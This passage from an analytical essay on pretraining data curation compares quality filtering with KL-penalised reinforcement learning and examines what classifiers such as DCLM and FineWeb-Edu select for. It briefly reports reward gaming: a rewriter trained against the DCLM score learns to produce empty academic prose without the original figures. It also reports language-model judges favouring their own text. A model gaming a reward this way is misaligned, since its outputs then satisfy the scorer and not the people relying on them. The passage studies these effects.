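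*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for steering a finished model towards text that scores well as a whole, and explains the link to reinforcement learning. A value function gives the reward an agent can expect from its current situation onwards. If the situation is a partly written document, the reward is acceptance, and the raw distribution writes the rest, the value is $A$.

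Filtering makes tokens that raise this value more likely and tokens that lower it less likely. The ratio always averages 1 under the raw probabilities, so some tokens can gain probability only if others lose it. The product of the ratios over a whole document is $a(x)/Z$, the factor from the document-level formula.

In the three-part corpus, suppose 10 percent of assistant-style answers and 0.1 percent of other documents open with "Certainly". The word then opens about 0.3 percent of raw documents. Expected acceptance is 0.089 before the first token, which is the retention rate, and 0.43 after "Certainly", because two-thirds of the raw documents with that opening are assistant-style answers. Filtering therefore multiplies the frequency of the opening by the ratio of these values, 4.8, to about 1.4 percent of kept documents.

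Once the text is clearly an assistant-style answer, the expected acceptance stays at 0.6 whatever comes next, so the ratio is 1 and the filter has no further effect. The filter also has no further effect once the text is clearly a forum post. In this example, the filter mostly changes which kind of document the model starts to write when the prompt leaves that open. A filter that also distinguished good forum posts from bad ones would keep affecting the model's choices within a forum post.

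Because of the value function, a predictor can also favour a token for what it makes possible later. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses this formula explicitly. A small network estimates the chance that the finished text will have some property, and the system multiplies the language model's probabilities by that estimate. In one test, the system had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". Writing "clear" after seven syllables would have put the rhyme too early, so it wrote "pretty" first, and "clear" fell on the tenth syllable.

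A model trained on filtered text has no separate network to estimate these values, but Blondel and colleagues explain why it may not need one. Computing the values directly would take computation that grows exponentially with the length of the text. But the next-token predictor that best fits a set of complete documents already has them built into its probabilities, so fitting the documents is enough. Their exact result assumes a predictor that can represent any function of the preceding text, and a real network can only approximate that.

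### How far a filter can push

An acceptance probability cannot exceed 1, so filtering can raise a document's probability by at most a factor of $1/Z$. A hard filter raises the probability of every document it keeps by exactly that factor. The KL divergence of the kept text from the raw text is the average, over kept documents, of the log of the factor by which each document's probability changed. It therefore equals $\ln(1/Z)$ for a hard filter and is at most $\ln(1/Z)$ for a soft one.

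A hard filter that keeps 10 percent of documents moves the distribution by 2.3 nats per document, or about 0.002 nats per token if documents are 1,000 tokens long. A second filter that keeps half of the remaining documents lowers retention to 5 percent and raises the total to 3.0 nats per document.

The same bound limits how common any property can become. Assistant-style answers make up 2 percent of the raw text in the example, so a filter that keeps 10 percent of documents can raise their share to 20 percent at most, even if it recognises them perfectly. Repeating documents has a similar effect to filtering. Suppose a corpus includes one document seven times and the average document once. It has the same proportions as a much larger raw collection after a filter that always keeps the first document and has a one in seven chance of keeping the average one.

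The figure per token is small because it is an average that includes many tokens that barely affect a document's chances. Filtering can still matter at a single token, as with "Certainly", where the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.6 nats.

The shares of different kinds of document also don't capture everything that changes. If the filter in the example is a hard one, it moves the distribution by $\ln(1/0.089)$, or 2.42 nats, and the change in the three shares accounts for only 0.51 of that. The other 1.91, which a check of the source mix alone would miss, comes from selection within each kind of document. For example, the forum posts that pass are a particular 5 percent of all forum posts.

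Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. With the reward $\ln a(x)$, the optimal distribution is proportional to $p(x)\,a(x)^{1/\beta}$. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 changes the mix to about 10 percent forum posts, 58 percent textbook prose and 32 percent assistant-style answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, assistant-style answers make up 94 percent. To produce that last mix, a filter would have to discard about 98 percent of the documents.

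The supply of text limits how far a filter can move the distribution. A hard filter that moved it by 20 nats would keep about one document in 485 million, or about 520 of the 252.6 billion documents in Olmo 3's starting collection. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it draws samples from the model itself. Each round of training makes high-scoring outputs more common in the next round of samples, so training can continue from there.

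The KL penalty limits this process, but so can stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Hubinger and colleagues note that explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping this way.

Like filtering, a single round of choosing among a model's outputs can raise a sample's probability only by a limited factor. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a setting in which users pick one of $K$ generated samples, and the probability of any sample rises by less than a factor of $K$. Picking one of ten is therefore comparable to a filter with 10 percent retention, but repeating the process over several generations of models can raise the probability much further.

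### Where the equivalence fails

The derivation compares two ideal end points, and real training may fall short of them in different ways.

If a network lacks the capacity to represent the filtered corpus's distribution $D$ exactly, the direction of the KL divergence affects what it learns. Next-token training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,p_\theta)$, which is very large if the model gives almost no probability to text that the corpus contains. A small model trained this way therefore spreads its probability across forum posts, textbooks and assistant-style answers, and it may produce clumsy mixtures of them. KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,D)$, which is very large if the model often writes text that has almost no probability under $D$. A small model trained with this objective may omit one of those kinds of text altogether. Zhao and colleagues call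 this behaviour "mode-dropping" and associate it with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

Even a large network is trained on only a finite sample from $D$ and has to generalize to the rest, which can be hard. In their work on couplets, Yang and Klein also fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on text labelled for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, then prompted it for all three properties together. It succeeded for 21 percent of 154 opening lines from Shakespeare, whereas their system with explicit estimates succeeded for 44 percent. Both methods are meant to approximate the same conditional distribution, but the training text contained almost no correct couplets, so each method had to combine properties that mostly appeared separately.

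Even so, a partial fit to the kept text guarantees something. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training on curated examples maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when the reward is sparse, meaning that most outputs earn nothing. The inequality $u \ge 1 + \ln u$ gives a simple version of such a bound. Applied to $u = p_\theta(x)/p(x)$, it shows that

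$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[a(x)\right] \;\ge\; Z\left(1 + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p(x)}\right]\right)$$

The left side is the share of the model's own writing that the filter would keep. The right side is a guaranteed minimum for that share, and it rises whenever the model's loss on the filtered corpus falls, even though the loss has no term for the filter.

The guarantee is weak, though. With a hard filter that keeps 10 percent of the text, a perfect model of the filtered corpus would pass the filter every time, but the bound guarantees a pass rate of only 33 percent. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes in its description of Qin and Springenberg's method that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the reference distribution. Qin and Springenberg address this by giving more weight to preferred examples, which brings the training closer to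 reinforcement learning than plain filtering does.

Strict filters also tend to force repetition. If too little text gets through, developers have to train on it for several epochs (full passes over the data), and the network can lower its loss by memorising particular documents rather than learning the distribution they came from. Nait Saada and colleagues avoided this by filtering loosely enough that they never had to repeat data. They also point out that clean text may be easier to learn from, an effect the formula does not include. A better benchmark score after filtering therefore does not by itself show that the model has adopted the filter's preferences.

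Finally, a filter can choose only among existing documents, whereas a model in reinforcement learning can explore by trying something new and seeing how it scores. Swamy et al. (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, find that reinforcement learning has an advantage on problems where a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. However, exploration also allows a model to discover outputs that exploit flaws in the reward. A filter with the same flaws can let through only the examples of such outputs that are already in the raw text.

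The filtered model is also never trained on the text the filter rejected. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes dropping low-reward examples as a way to keep training stable, since lowering the probability of bad examples directly can fail catastrophically. But the model then learns nothing specific about bad text, which becomes less probable only because the probabilities of all texts must add up to one.

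### An early test in pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest early comparison of filtering with other ways to use a reward in pretraining. The team trained networks with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens each. In separate experiments, they tried to reduce offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and code that breaks Python's standard style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line, and the team compared ordinary pretraining with five methods that used the ratings.

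One method, a hard filter, dropped documents whose average rating was below a threshold and repeated the rest until the model had seen as many tokens as the other models.

Another was *conditional training*, which keeps all the text but puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line. The team then generated text by prompting the model with the "good" marker. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of text given that marker has the form $p(x)a(x)/Z$, so prompting with the marker shifts the distribution in the same way a filter would. But this shift depends on the prompt. The model has also learned from the bad text, and someone who leaves out the "good" marker can still get that text from it.

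Conditional training did best overall. Average toxicity, the scorer's estimated probability that a sample of the model's text was offensive, was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The conditionally trained model was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary model on a reading test that involves predicting the last word of a passage.

Filtering came first or second at reducing the unwanted text in all three experiments, and it was the best method for code style. But in the experiments on personal information and code style, it moved the model's output further from that of a much larger OpenAI model than any other method did. The team used this distance as a rough measure of lost capability. The measure favours models trained in the ordinary way, and the filtered model did comparatively well on a benchmark of programming problems. The experiments also cannot separate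 the harm of removing text from the harm of repeating what was left.

A third method, reward-weighted regression, shows how little the theory guarantees. It multiplies each segment's contribution to the training objective by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the segment's rating, so it resembles the KL-penalised optimum more directly than the other methods do. But it reduced the unwanted text only slightly and made the model much less capable.

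Korbak and colleagues also tried ordinary pretraining followed by conditional training for the last half or the last tenth of the tokens. For personal information, the final scores were 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with the last half and 0.0023 with the last tenth (lower is better). They took this as evidence that avoiding learning a behaviour is better than unlearning it later. When they searched for prompts that would bring out the unwanted text, models trained with conditional training or filtering produced less of it than ordinary ones. The amount still rose over ten rounds of searching, with no sign of levelling off.

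These models were very small even for their time, and Olmo 3's main training mix has almost 1,800 times as many tokens as they were trained on. But larger projects took up the idea. Korbak and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2, which got good results on toxicity with markers in only a fraction of its pretraining data.

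## What quality classifiers select for

Korbak and colleagues scored text for properties that most readers could recognise, such as offensive language or stray email addresses. Developers of large models usually filter for "quality" instead. The word has no agreed definition, and the people who built the best-known classifiers based theirs on quite different sources.

### Three definitions of quality

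OpenAI set the pattern for later quality classifiers with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that the team found lightly filtered web text worse than curated text, so they selected Common Crawl pages by their similarity to trusted reference corpora. The classifier's positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and its negative examples were ordinary Common Crawl pages. Nobody judged the examples one by one, and the positive ones counted as good because Wikipedia's editors, a publisher or some Reddit users had already approved of them for their own reasons.

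The filter had no fixed cut-off. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, describes the rule. For each document, the filter draws a random threshold $\tau$ from a Pareto distribution and keeps the document if $\tau > 1 - s$, where $s$ is its score between 0 and 1. For a Pareto distribution that starts at zero, the chance of keeping the document is

$$a(x) = (2 - s(x))^{-\alpha}$$

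where $\alpha$ sets the strictness. At $\alpha = 3$, a document with a score of 0 has a 12.5 percent chance of getting through, and one with a score of 0.5 has a 30 percent chance. At $\alpha = 8$, those chances fall to 0.4 and 3.9 percent. A document with a score of 1 always passes. In the reward formula for filters, $\alpha$ does the work of $1/\beta$, so raising it is like weakening the KL penalty.

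GPT-3's filter cut the crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, and Gao puts the share discarded at about 98.7 percent. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an open dataset, used the same method but took its positive examples from a single source, an open re-creation of WebText called OpenWebText2. It set $\alpha$ to 3 and kept about 24 percent.

The team also trained GPT-3 directly on the reference corpora. Wikipedia and an enlarged WebText made up about 4 percent of the available tokens but a quarter of the training mix, because the team repeated them about three times and used less than half of the filtered crawl. Later developers built similar classifiers with different examples. *AboutMe* (2024) lists LLaMA and RedPajama as using a classifier for pages that Wikipedia cites as references.

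FineWeb-Edu, a dataset from *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), selects pages using written instructions instead of reference corpora. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes the method. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters rates the educational value of a sample of web pages from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion in its prompt that a page meets. Running a model of that size over a whole crawl would take too much compute, so the developers trained a model with 110 million parameters to copy its ratings. The smaller model reads at most 512 tokens, fewer than many web pages contain.

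This design needs no separate set of negatives, since each rated page is an example of the score it received. The usual cut-off is a score of 3. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens and FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion, so the filter keeps about 9 percent of the text.

*DataComp-LM* also introduced its own filter, generally known as DCLM. It uses fastText, a very simple classifier that scores a document by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half positive and half negative. The positives were high-scoring posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and examples from OpenHermes 2.5, whose creator describes it as "synthetic data for generalist LLM assistants". The negatives were random web pages that had already passed rule-based cleaning. The filter keeps the top 10 percent of documents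 by score. Together with the earlier cleaning and deduplication, it reduces a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion.

A page's DCLM score therefore measures how much its wording resembles an assistant's response or a popular explanation, compared with the rest of the web. Selecting pages by this score comes close to directly favoring assistant-style text in pretraining, before anyone trains the model to be an assistant.

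### How the DCLM team chose its examples

The team chose these positives because they raised benchmark scores. To compare sets of positives, they filtered the same pool with each set, kept the top tenth, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each result. CORE is their average score over 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent.

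| Positive examples | CORE | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books (as for GPT-3) | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Questions and explanations did better than encyclopedia articles and books. One plausible reason is that most of the tests consist of questions, and a corpus rich in answers prepares a model for them. The comparison combines the model-written source with the human-written one, so we can't tell from it which contributed more.

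The simple classifier also beat more elaborate methods. In a comparison with smaller models, it scored 30.2 on CORE, while prompting a language model to judge whether each document is helpful scored 28.6. Ranking pages by how likely other pages are to link to them scored 26.1, below the 27.5 for no quality filter. The team also reports that human judgements of quality were of limited use in finding good training data. So in this design, "quality" means whatever raises the scores on a particular set of tests, not what a careful reader would call good writing.

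*DataComp-LM* considers whether using instruction data this way uses up the gains that instruction tuning would otherwise bring later, and finds that it does not. This settles the worry about performance but leaves open whether the base model's manner changes.

Later work has moved further in the same direction. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained classifiers for many languages. Their extended set of positive examples includes about 75,000 conversations between people and GPT-4, synthetic instruction data made for training another assistant, and multilingual exam questions. The negative examples are random web pages. The classifier's input is embeddings rather than the words themselves. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a multilingual model computes so that texts with similar meanings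 get similar numbers.

For models with one billion parameters, average accuracy on Spanish tests was 36.4 percent without filtering and 38.6 percent with the multilingual classifier. French text selected by a classifier trained only on Nordic languages led to higher average test accuracy than text selected by one trained on French. Turki and colleagues take this as a sign that high-quality text shares features across languages. But they acknowledge that the classifier may instead have learned formatting that the positive examples share in every language, such as the templates of instruction data. The positive examples also include exam questions from multilingual MMLU, and the tests include versions of it, which further complicates the interpretation.

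### When stricter filtering makes a model worse

Gao tested what happens as a GPT-3-style filter becomes stricter. He trained a fastText classifier with OpenWebText2 as positives and unfiltered Common Crawl as negatives, then varied $\alpha$ from 1 to 8, which discarded between 41 and 93 percent of documents. For each setting, he trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of the surviving text and ran 13 tests. Average accuracy rose at first and then fell. On almost every test, a less filtered corpus gave better results than the most heavily filtered one. Every model had the same amount of text, so a shortage of data can't explain the decline.

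Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for it. Discarding the lowest-scoring documents mostly removes junk. Little junk remains among the highest-scoring documents, so a stricter filter increasingly selects for text that superficially resembles the pages Reddit users link to.

To check this, Gao trained a second classifier to distinguish a collection of books from OpenWebText, and applied it to the filtered corpora. Junk doesn't resemble books, so a filter that favoured good writing in general should increase the share of book-like text as it gets stricter. The share stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60 percent of documents, then dropped sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts fell even earlier. However, the classifier counts a document as book-like only in comparison with OpenWebText,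 so the check shows that the corpus moved towards OpenWebText's Reddit-linked pages, but not how much book-like prose remained.

Such a filter excludes some groups of writers more than others. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) applied a GPT-3-style filter to articles from US high-school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not match other reasonable standards, including factual reliability and literary acclaim. The usual defence of a filter, that it separates articles from spam, does not apply to these differences because all of the articles were student journalism.

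How strict a filter should be depends on the positive examples it was trained on. With DCLM's examples, keeping 10 percent of documents gave a CORE score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for 15 percent and 38.7 for 20 percent, so filtering this strictly did not yet cause the decline Gao found. The right strictness also depends on how much text and computing power a developer has. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models trained on a small pool of 670 million tokens did better with the unfiltered pool than with any of five filtered versions, provided they had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. The filtered versions were smaller, so models repeated them more often, which may have caused some of the damage. Still, a filter that removed only worthless text should not have done worse than no filter, so at least some of the removed text was useful to models that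 had time to learn from it.

### Distinctive text rather than typical text

People usually justify a quality classifier by saying that the reference set would be ideal training text if there were enough of it, and that the classifier finds more. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a web corpus, using each of several reference sets. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter got stricter.

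As filtering became stricter, the models got better at predicting most reference sets up to a point, then got worse. If stricter filtering had kept making the text more like the reference set, the predictions should have kept improving. For two reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web did. One of these was OpenOrca, a collection of instruction data that language models helped to write. Accuracy and prediction improved together only when the reference set was made up of questions from ARC-Easy itself.

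The explanation lies in what a classifier computes. Write $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ for the probability of document $x$ in the reference set and $p_{\mathrm{web}}(x)$ for its probability in the web corpus. Given equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best possible classifier gives the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + p_{\mathrm{web}}(x)}$$

A quality classifier's score depends only on the ratio of a document's probability in the reference set to its probability on the web. A document that is rare in both still gets a high score if it is much more common in the reference set.

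Suppose that plain explanatory prose makes up 60 percent of a reference set and 40 percent of the web, while numbered, step-by-step answers make up 10 percent of the reference set and 0.5 percent of the web. The prose is 1.5 times as common in the reference set as on the web, and the answers are 20 times as common, so the prose scores 0.60 and the answers score 0.95. A strict filter keeps the answers and discards the prose, even though the reference set contains six times as much prose. A model trained on the filtered data will predict most of the reference set poorly.

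Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score and measured how well the models predicted each tenth. As the filter became stricter, the models steadily improved on the top tenth and got sharply worse on the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also closer to the benchmark questions. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top tenth improved its accuracy on ARC-Easy, but fine-tuning on the whole reference set did not.

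They also tried a method that does imitate the reference set, by sampling web text to match its distribution. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on this sample predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selection, but did worse on the benchmark. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, the models trained on the matched sample did better on both measures, because ARC-Easy was also the benchmark.

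*DataComp-LM* reports that adding Wikipedia, books and other traditional sources to weakly filtered web text raised the CORE score by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but adding them to DCLM's filtered text lowered it by 1.2. On these tests, the filtered web pages were better training text than the sources earlier developers had treated as the standard of quality.

Nait Saada and colleagues make the stronger claim that filtered text can be better training data than the reference set, even when the reference set is large enough to train on. To test this, they used OpenOrca to select the top 20 percent of a web corpus, treated that selection as a new reference set, and filtered again to get the top 1 percent. A model trained on the second selection reached 53.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50.1 percent for the first. But the new reference set was a fifth of a web corpus rather than a curated collection,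 so the improvement may come partly from filtering more strictly.

The classifier score probably does not measure quality in any deeper sense. Nait Saada and colleagues propose that if one dataset is cleaner than another, training on the clean one should sometimes give better predictions even on the dirty one, because clean text is easier to learn from. This held when they made text dirty on purpose by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they compared text with different classifier scores. When they divided web text into bands by its score against OpenOrca, both the bottom 30 percent and the top 5 percent did worse by this standard than the middle. They conclude that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject than of quality.

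The classifier accidentally learned to score shorter documents higher, because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web documents. The bias went away only when the team picked negative examples similar in length to OpenOrca's documents.

Strict filters matter for hidden objectives because they exaggerate whatever features distinguish the reference set from the web. Assistant data contains much ordinary prose, as the web does, but differs in its direct replies to requests, orderly steps and even, helpful tone. A classifier with assistant data among its positive examples can be expected to raise the share of those features by more than their frequency in the assistant data would suggest.

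### Whether classifiers favour model-written text

People also write orderly explanations, so a filter that prefers assistant-style text may not specifically prefer text that assistants wrote. The DCLM filter gives the clearest reason to suspect such a preference, since its positive examples include model-written responses. FineWeb-Edu's scores come from a language model's judgement, which could be biased in a subtler way. GPT-3's filter used neither model-written positives nor a language model's judgement.

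Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much style affects the scores that educational classifiers give. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

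| Average score of the pages | FineWeb-Edu | NemoCurator Mixtral | NemoCurator Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| After rewriting | 1.49 | 1.60 | 1.59 |

An average gain of 0.3 points matters because it can move pages over the cut-off. With a cut-off of 3, the FineWeb-Edu classifier accepted about 6 percent of the rewritten pages whose originals it would have rejected. That is a large addition, since FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9 percent of FineWeb's text. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

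The experiment changed several things at once, though. A language model did all the rewriting, so the gain could come from the encyclopedic style, some other habit of the model's prose, or the removal of menus and clutter. The model may also have added or dropped information despite its instructions. Comparing the model with human writers doing the same task would separate these effects.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked people to apply FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions to 100 documents. The human scores were on average 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. This suggests that the model scores documents too high, but if it does so by the same amount for every document, the ranking stays the same and the cut-off just corresponds to a lower human score. The sample was also unrepresentative, because the documents were chosen for having the largest changes in classifier score after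 rewriting.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models tend to rate their own summaries above others that people consider equally good. The bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. If the same bias affects ratings of web pages, a small classifier that copies a Llama model's ratings could inherit a preference for prose like Llama's. This is a conjecture about FineWeb-Edu, where the Llama model scored pages against a list of educational criteria and the small classifier may not pick up the cues that a large model uses.

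*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the DCLM classifier. Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to rewrite rejected web pages into useful training text. They rewarded it for quality and for keeping the original's meaning, format and approximate length. In one variant, the quality reward was the DCLM classifier's score. That score soon rose high and stayed there, while the rewriter drifted into an academic tone.

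One example is a web page with five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War, including the number of dead from five countries. The rewritten version opens with "The text outlines five significant facts regarding Gallipoli." It goes on to use "Additionally", "Furthermore" and "Finally", and mentions a "detailed account of the casualties", but contains none of the figures. A classifier that works from words and pairs of words can rate a description of a detailed account as highly as the account itself.

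Unlike a filter, the rewriter could search for whatever wording scored best. The example shows what kind of writing the score favors, but a typical page in a DCLM-filtered corpus will be much less extreme.

In their main version, Yu and Xiong instead used a quality reward from DataMan, a language model that rates text on 13 criteria. The rewriter never received the DCLM score in training, but its output still scored very well on it. The top tenth of the original pages scored above about 0.018, while the top tenth of the rewritten pages scored above 0.2. Nearly two-thirds of those rewrites came from pages outside the original top tenth.

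One of them was a forum page about a job interview. In the original, a candidate works out a binary arithmetic problem with the words "i THINK since FF is 1111 1111", among links for signing in and adding comments. The rewritten version states the question, explains the steps in full sentences and gives the same answer, so the speaker sounds somewhat like a patient tutor instead of an unsure candidate. The page's score rose from the 5th percentile to the 98th, though the mathematics had not changed.

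However, many of these rewrites may have deserved their higher scores. Models with 400 million parameters scored 20.2 on Yu and Xiong's version of CORE after training on high-scoring rewrites alone, compared with 19.0 for high-scoring originals. Text also did not get the very high scores just because a model wrote it. Among the other rewriting methods that Yu and Xiong compared, the best raised the cut-off for the top tenth only to about 0.03. Much of the jump came from training the rewriter to score well with a judge of quality, and commercial chatbots have also been trained this way in some form.

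A classifier's score can work well for filtering and badly as a reward, or the other way round. When Yu and Xiong used DataMan to filter ordinary web pages, models reached 25.6 on CORE, barely above the 25.0 for random selection, while the DCLM classifier gave 28.6. As a reward for rewriting, DataMan worked, but the DCLM classifier led to empty academic prose. So a developer can't assume that a classifier that filters human-written pages well will remain reliable once models, or people using models, produce many of the pages.

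### Reasons the preference may be weaker in practice

The DCLM pool contains only pages that Common Crawl gathered before 2023. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so the pool held little chatbot text for the filter to select. If models trained on the filtered pages tend to write like an assistant, it is mostly because the filter selected human writing that resembles an assistant's.

The formula for the classifier's score implies a partial correction if developers train a new classifier on a newer crawl, with fresh web pages as negatives, because a style then scores lower as it becomes more common. In the invented example, step-by-step answers scored 0.95 because they were rare on the web. If chatbots wrote enough of them to raise their share of the web to 5 percent, the ratio would fall from 20 to 2 and the new classifier's score would be 0.67. Developers who reuse the released DCLM classifier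 on a newer crawl don't get this correction, because its negatives come from the older web.

Developers can also write rules against chatbot text. The Olmo 3 pipeline drops pages with stock spam phrases, and the same kind of rule could drop pages with phrases such as "As an AI language model". That would remove chatbot transcripts and carelessly copied output, but it would miss chatbot text that doesn't mention its author, such as an article on pruning roses. It would also keep human text written in a chatbot's style.

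The most direct way to measure whether a classifier selects for model-written text would be to run a detector for such text on a recent crawl before and after filtering, and see whether the flagged share rises. But a detector that often flags formal human prose would show a rise even if the filter had only favoured formality. Running the same test on pages from before 2020 would show how large that error is, because almost all the text flagged there would be human writing.

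## Other curation choices that set a target

A quality classifier judges documents one at a time. Developers also compare whole corpora by the test scores of models trained on them, remove text they consider unsafe, use language models to rewrite web pages, and add conversations written to train assistants. All of these choices change the target distribution.

### Recipes chosen by test score

The DCLM team picked its classifier's positive examples by training a model on each candidate selection and comparing scores. Ettinger and colleagues made many of their decisions about Olmo 3's data in a similar way, often with models too small to pass any exam. A model with 30 million parameters may do no better than guessing on tests of mathematics or code, so its number of correct answers reveals little about its training text. The team instead measured how much probability the model gave to the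 correct answer, in bits per byte:

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{-\log_2 p_\theta(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}$$

A 20-byte answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte, and lower is better. The mixture of web topics that the team chose lowered the average score by 0.056 bits per byte in models with one billion parameters. A reduction of that size roughly doubles the probability of a 20-byte answer.

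The pretraining loss is also a negative log-probability, but of the corpus instead of benchmark answers. Choosing a recipe by bits per byte therefore puts one optimisation inside another. If $w$ is the recipe and $D_w$ is the distribution of the corpus it produces, the procedure is

$$w^* = \arg\min_w\ \mathrm{BPB}(\theta_w), \qquad \theta_w = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_w}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

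The expression on the right is the network's training objective and has no term for benchmarks. The search on the left picks the recipe based only on benchmarks and limits on repeating data. A network can therefore become biased towards exam answers without training on an exam.

The full suite has 43 tasks. The team grouped tests that rank models similarly, using 23,000 scores from 70 open-weight models, and dropped tests that were too noisy to guide decisions. This is good statistical practice, but an ability then counts only if somebody can measure it easily and reliably. The suite also measures how well a base model predicts conversations from UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot dialogues. If that measure guides a decision, it favours recipes that make a base model better at imitating chatbots and their users.

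For midtraining, the team could also create text to suit the tests. They compared 25 sources of mathematical text in 80 short training runs and kept five. To make one of these sources, TinyMATH, they generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH benchmark's training set, with solutions in Python and discussions in conversational English. A short run on equal parts TinyMATH and web text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points.

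The team also searched the midtraining data for copies of benchmark questions and removed them. Leaked questions had inflated some scores, including on two reading tests. The data had also contained all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the model did better on GSM8K after the team removed the copies, probably because their format differed from the test's. Removing copies doesn't remove a benchmark's influence, though, because new problems modelled on its questions can remain in the data.

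To check for overfitting, the Olmo 3 team set aside four benchmarks and did not run them until after release. On the mathematics tests used in development, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 averaged 61.9, compared with 49.3 for Marin 32B, another fully open model. On DeepMind Math, one of the four set-aside benchmarks, Olmo 3 scored 29.6 and Marin 26.7. Olmo 3 kept more of its lead on a set-aside collection of reasoning tasks, where it scored 77.6 and Marin 70.1. The tests differ in content and difficulty, so the smaller lead in mathematics is only weak evidence that the recipe fitted the development tests too closely.

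Two experimental midtraining mixes show how much the choice of tests matters. One left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and the other left out question-answering and instruction data.

| Midtraining mix | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice (non-science) | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, instructions and web text | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics, code, reasoning and web text | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
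| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

The final mix is a sensible compromise between these columns. Abilities without a column, such as writing a convincing love letter, did not influence it.

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) describe a web dataset from the chip company Nvidia whose quality labels come directly from models' test scores. They used three classifiers to sort pages into 20 bands. For each band, they continued training a partly trained model on a mix in which that band made up about a third of the text. They then grouped the bands into five quality levels by the models' test scores. A page is labeled "medium" quality because models trained on pages with similar classifier scores got middling test results.

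### Removing unsafe text

Google's 2024 technical report on Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models, describes filtering the pretraining data to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances" and removing some personal information. The developers hoped to make harmful output less likely from the pretrained models as well as the fine-tuned ones, so the base model's behaviour was an explicit target. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developers likewise filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content and removed sensitive personal information.

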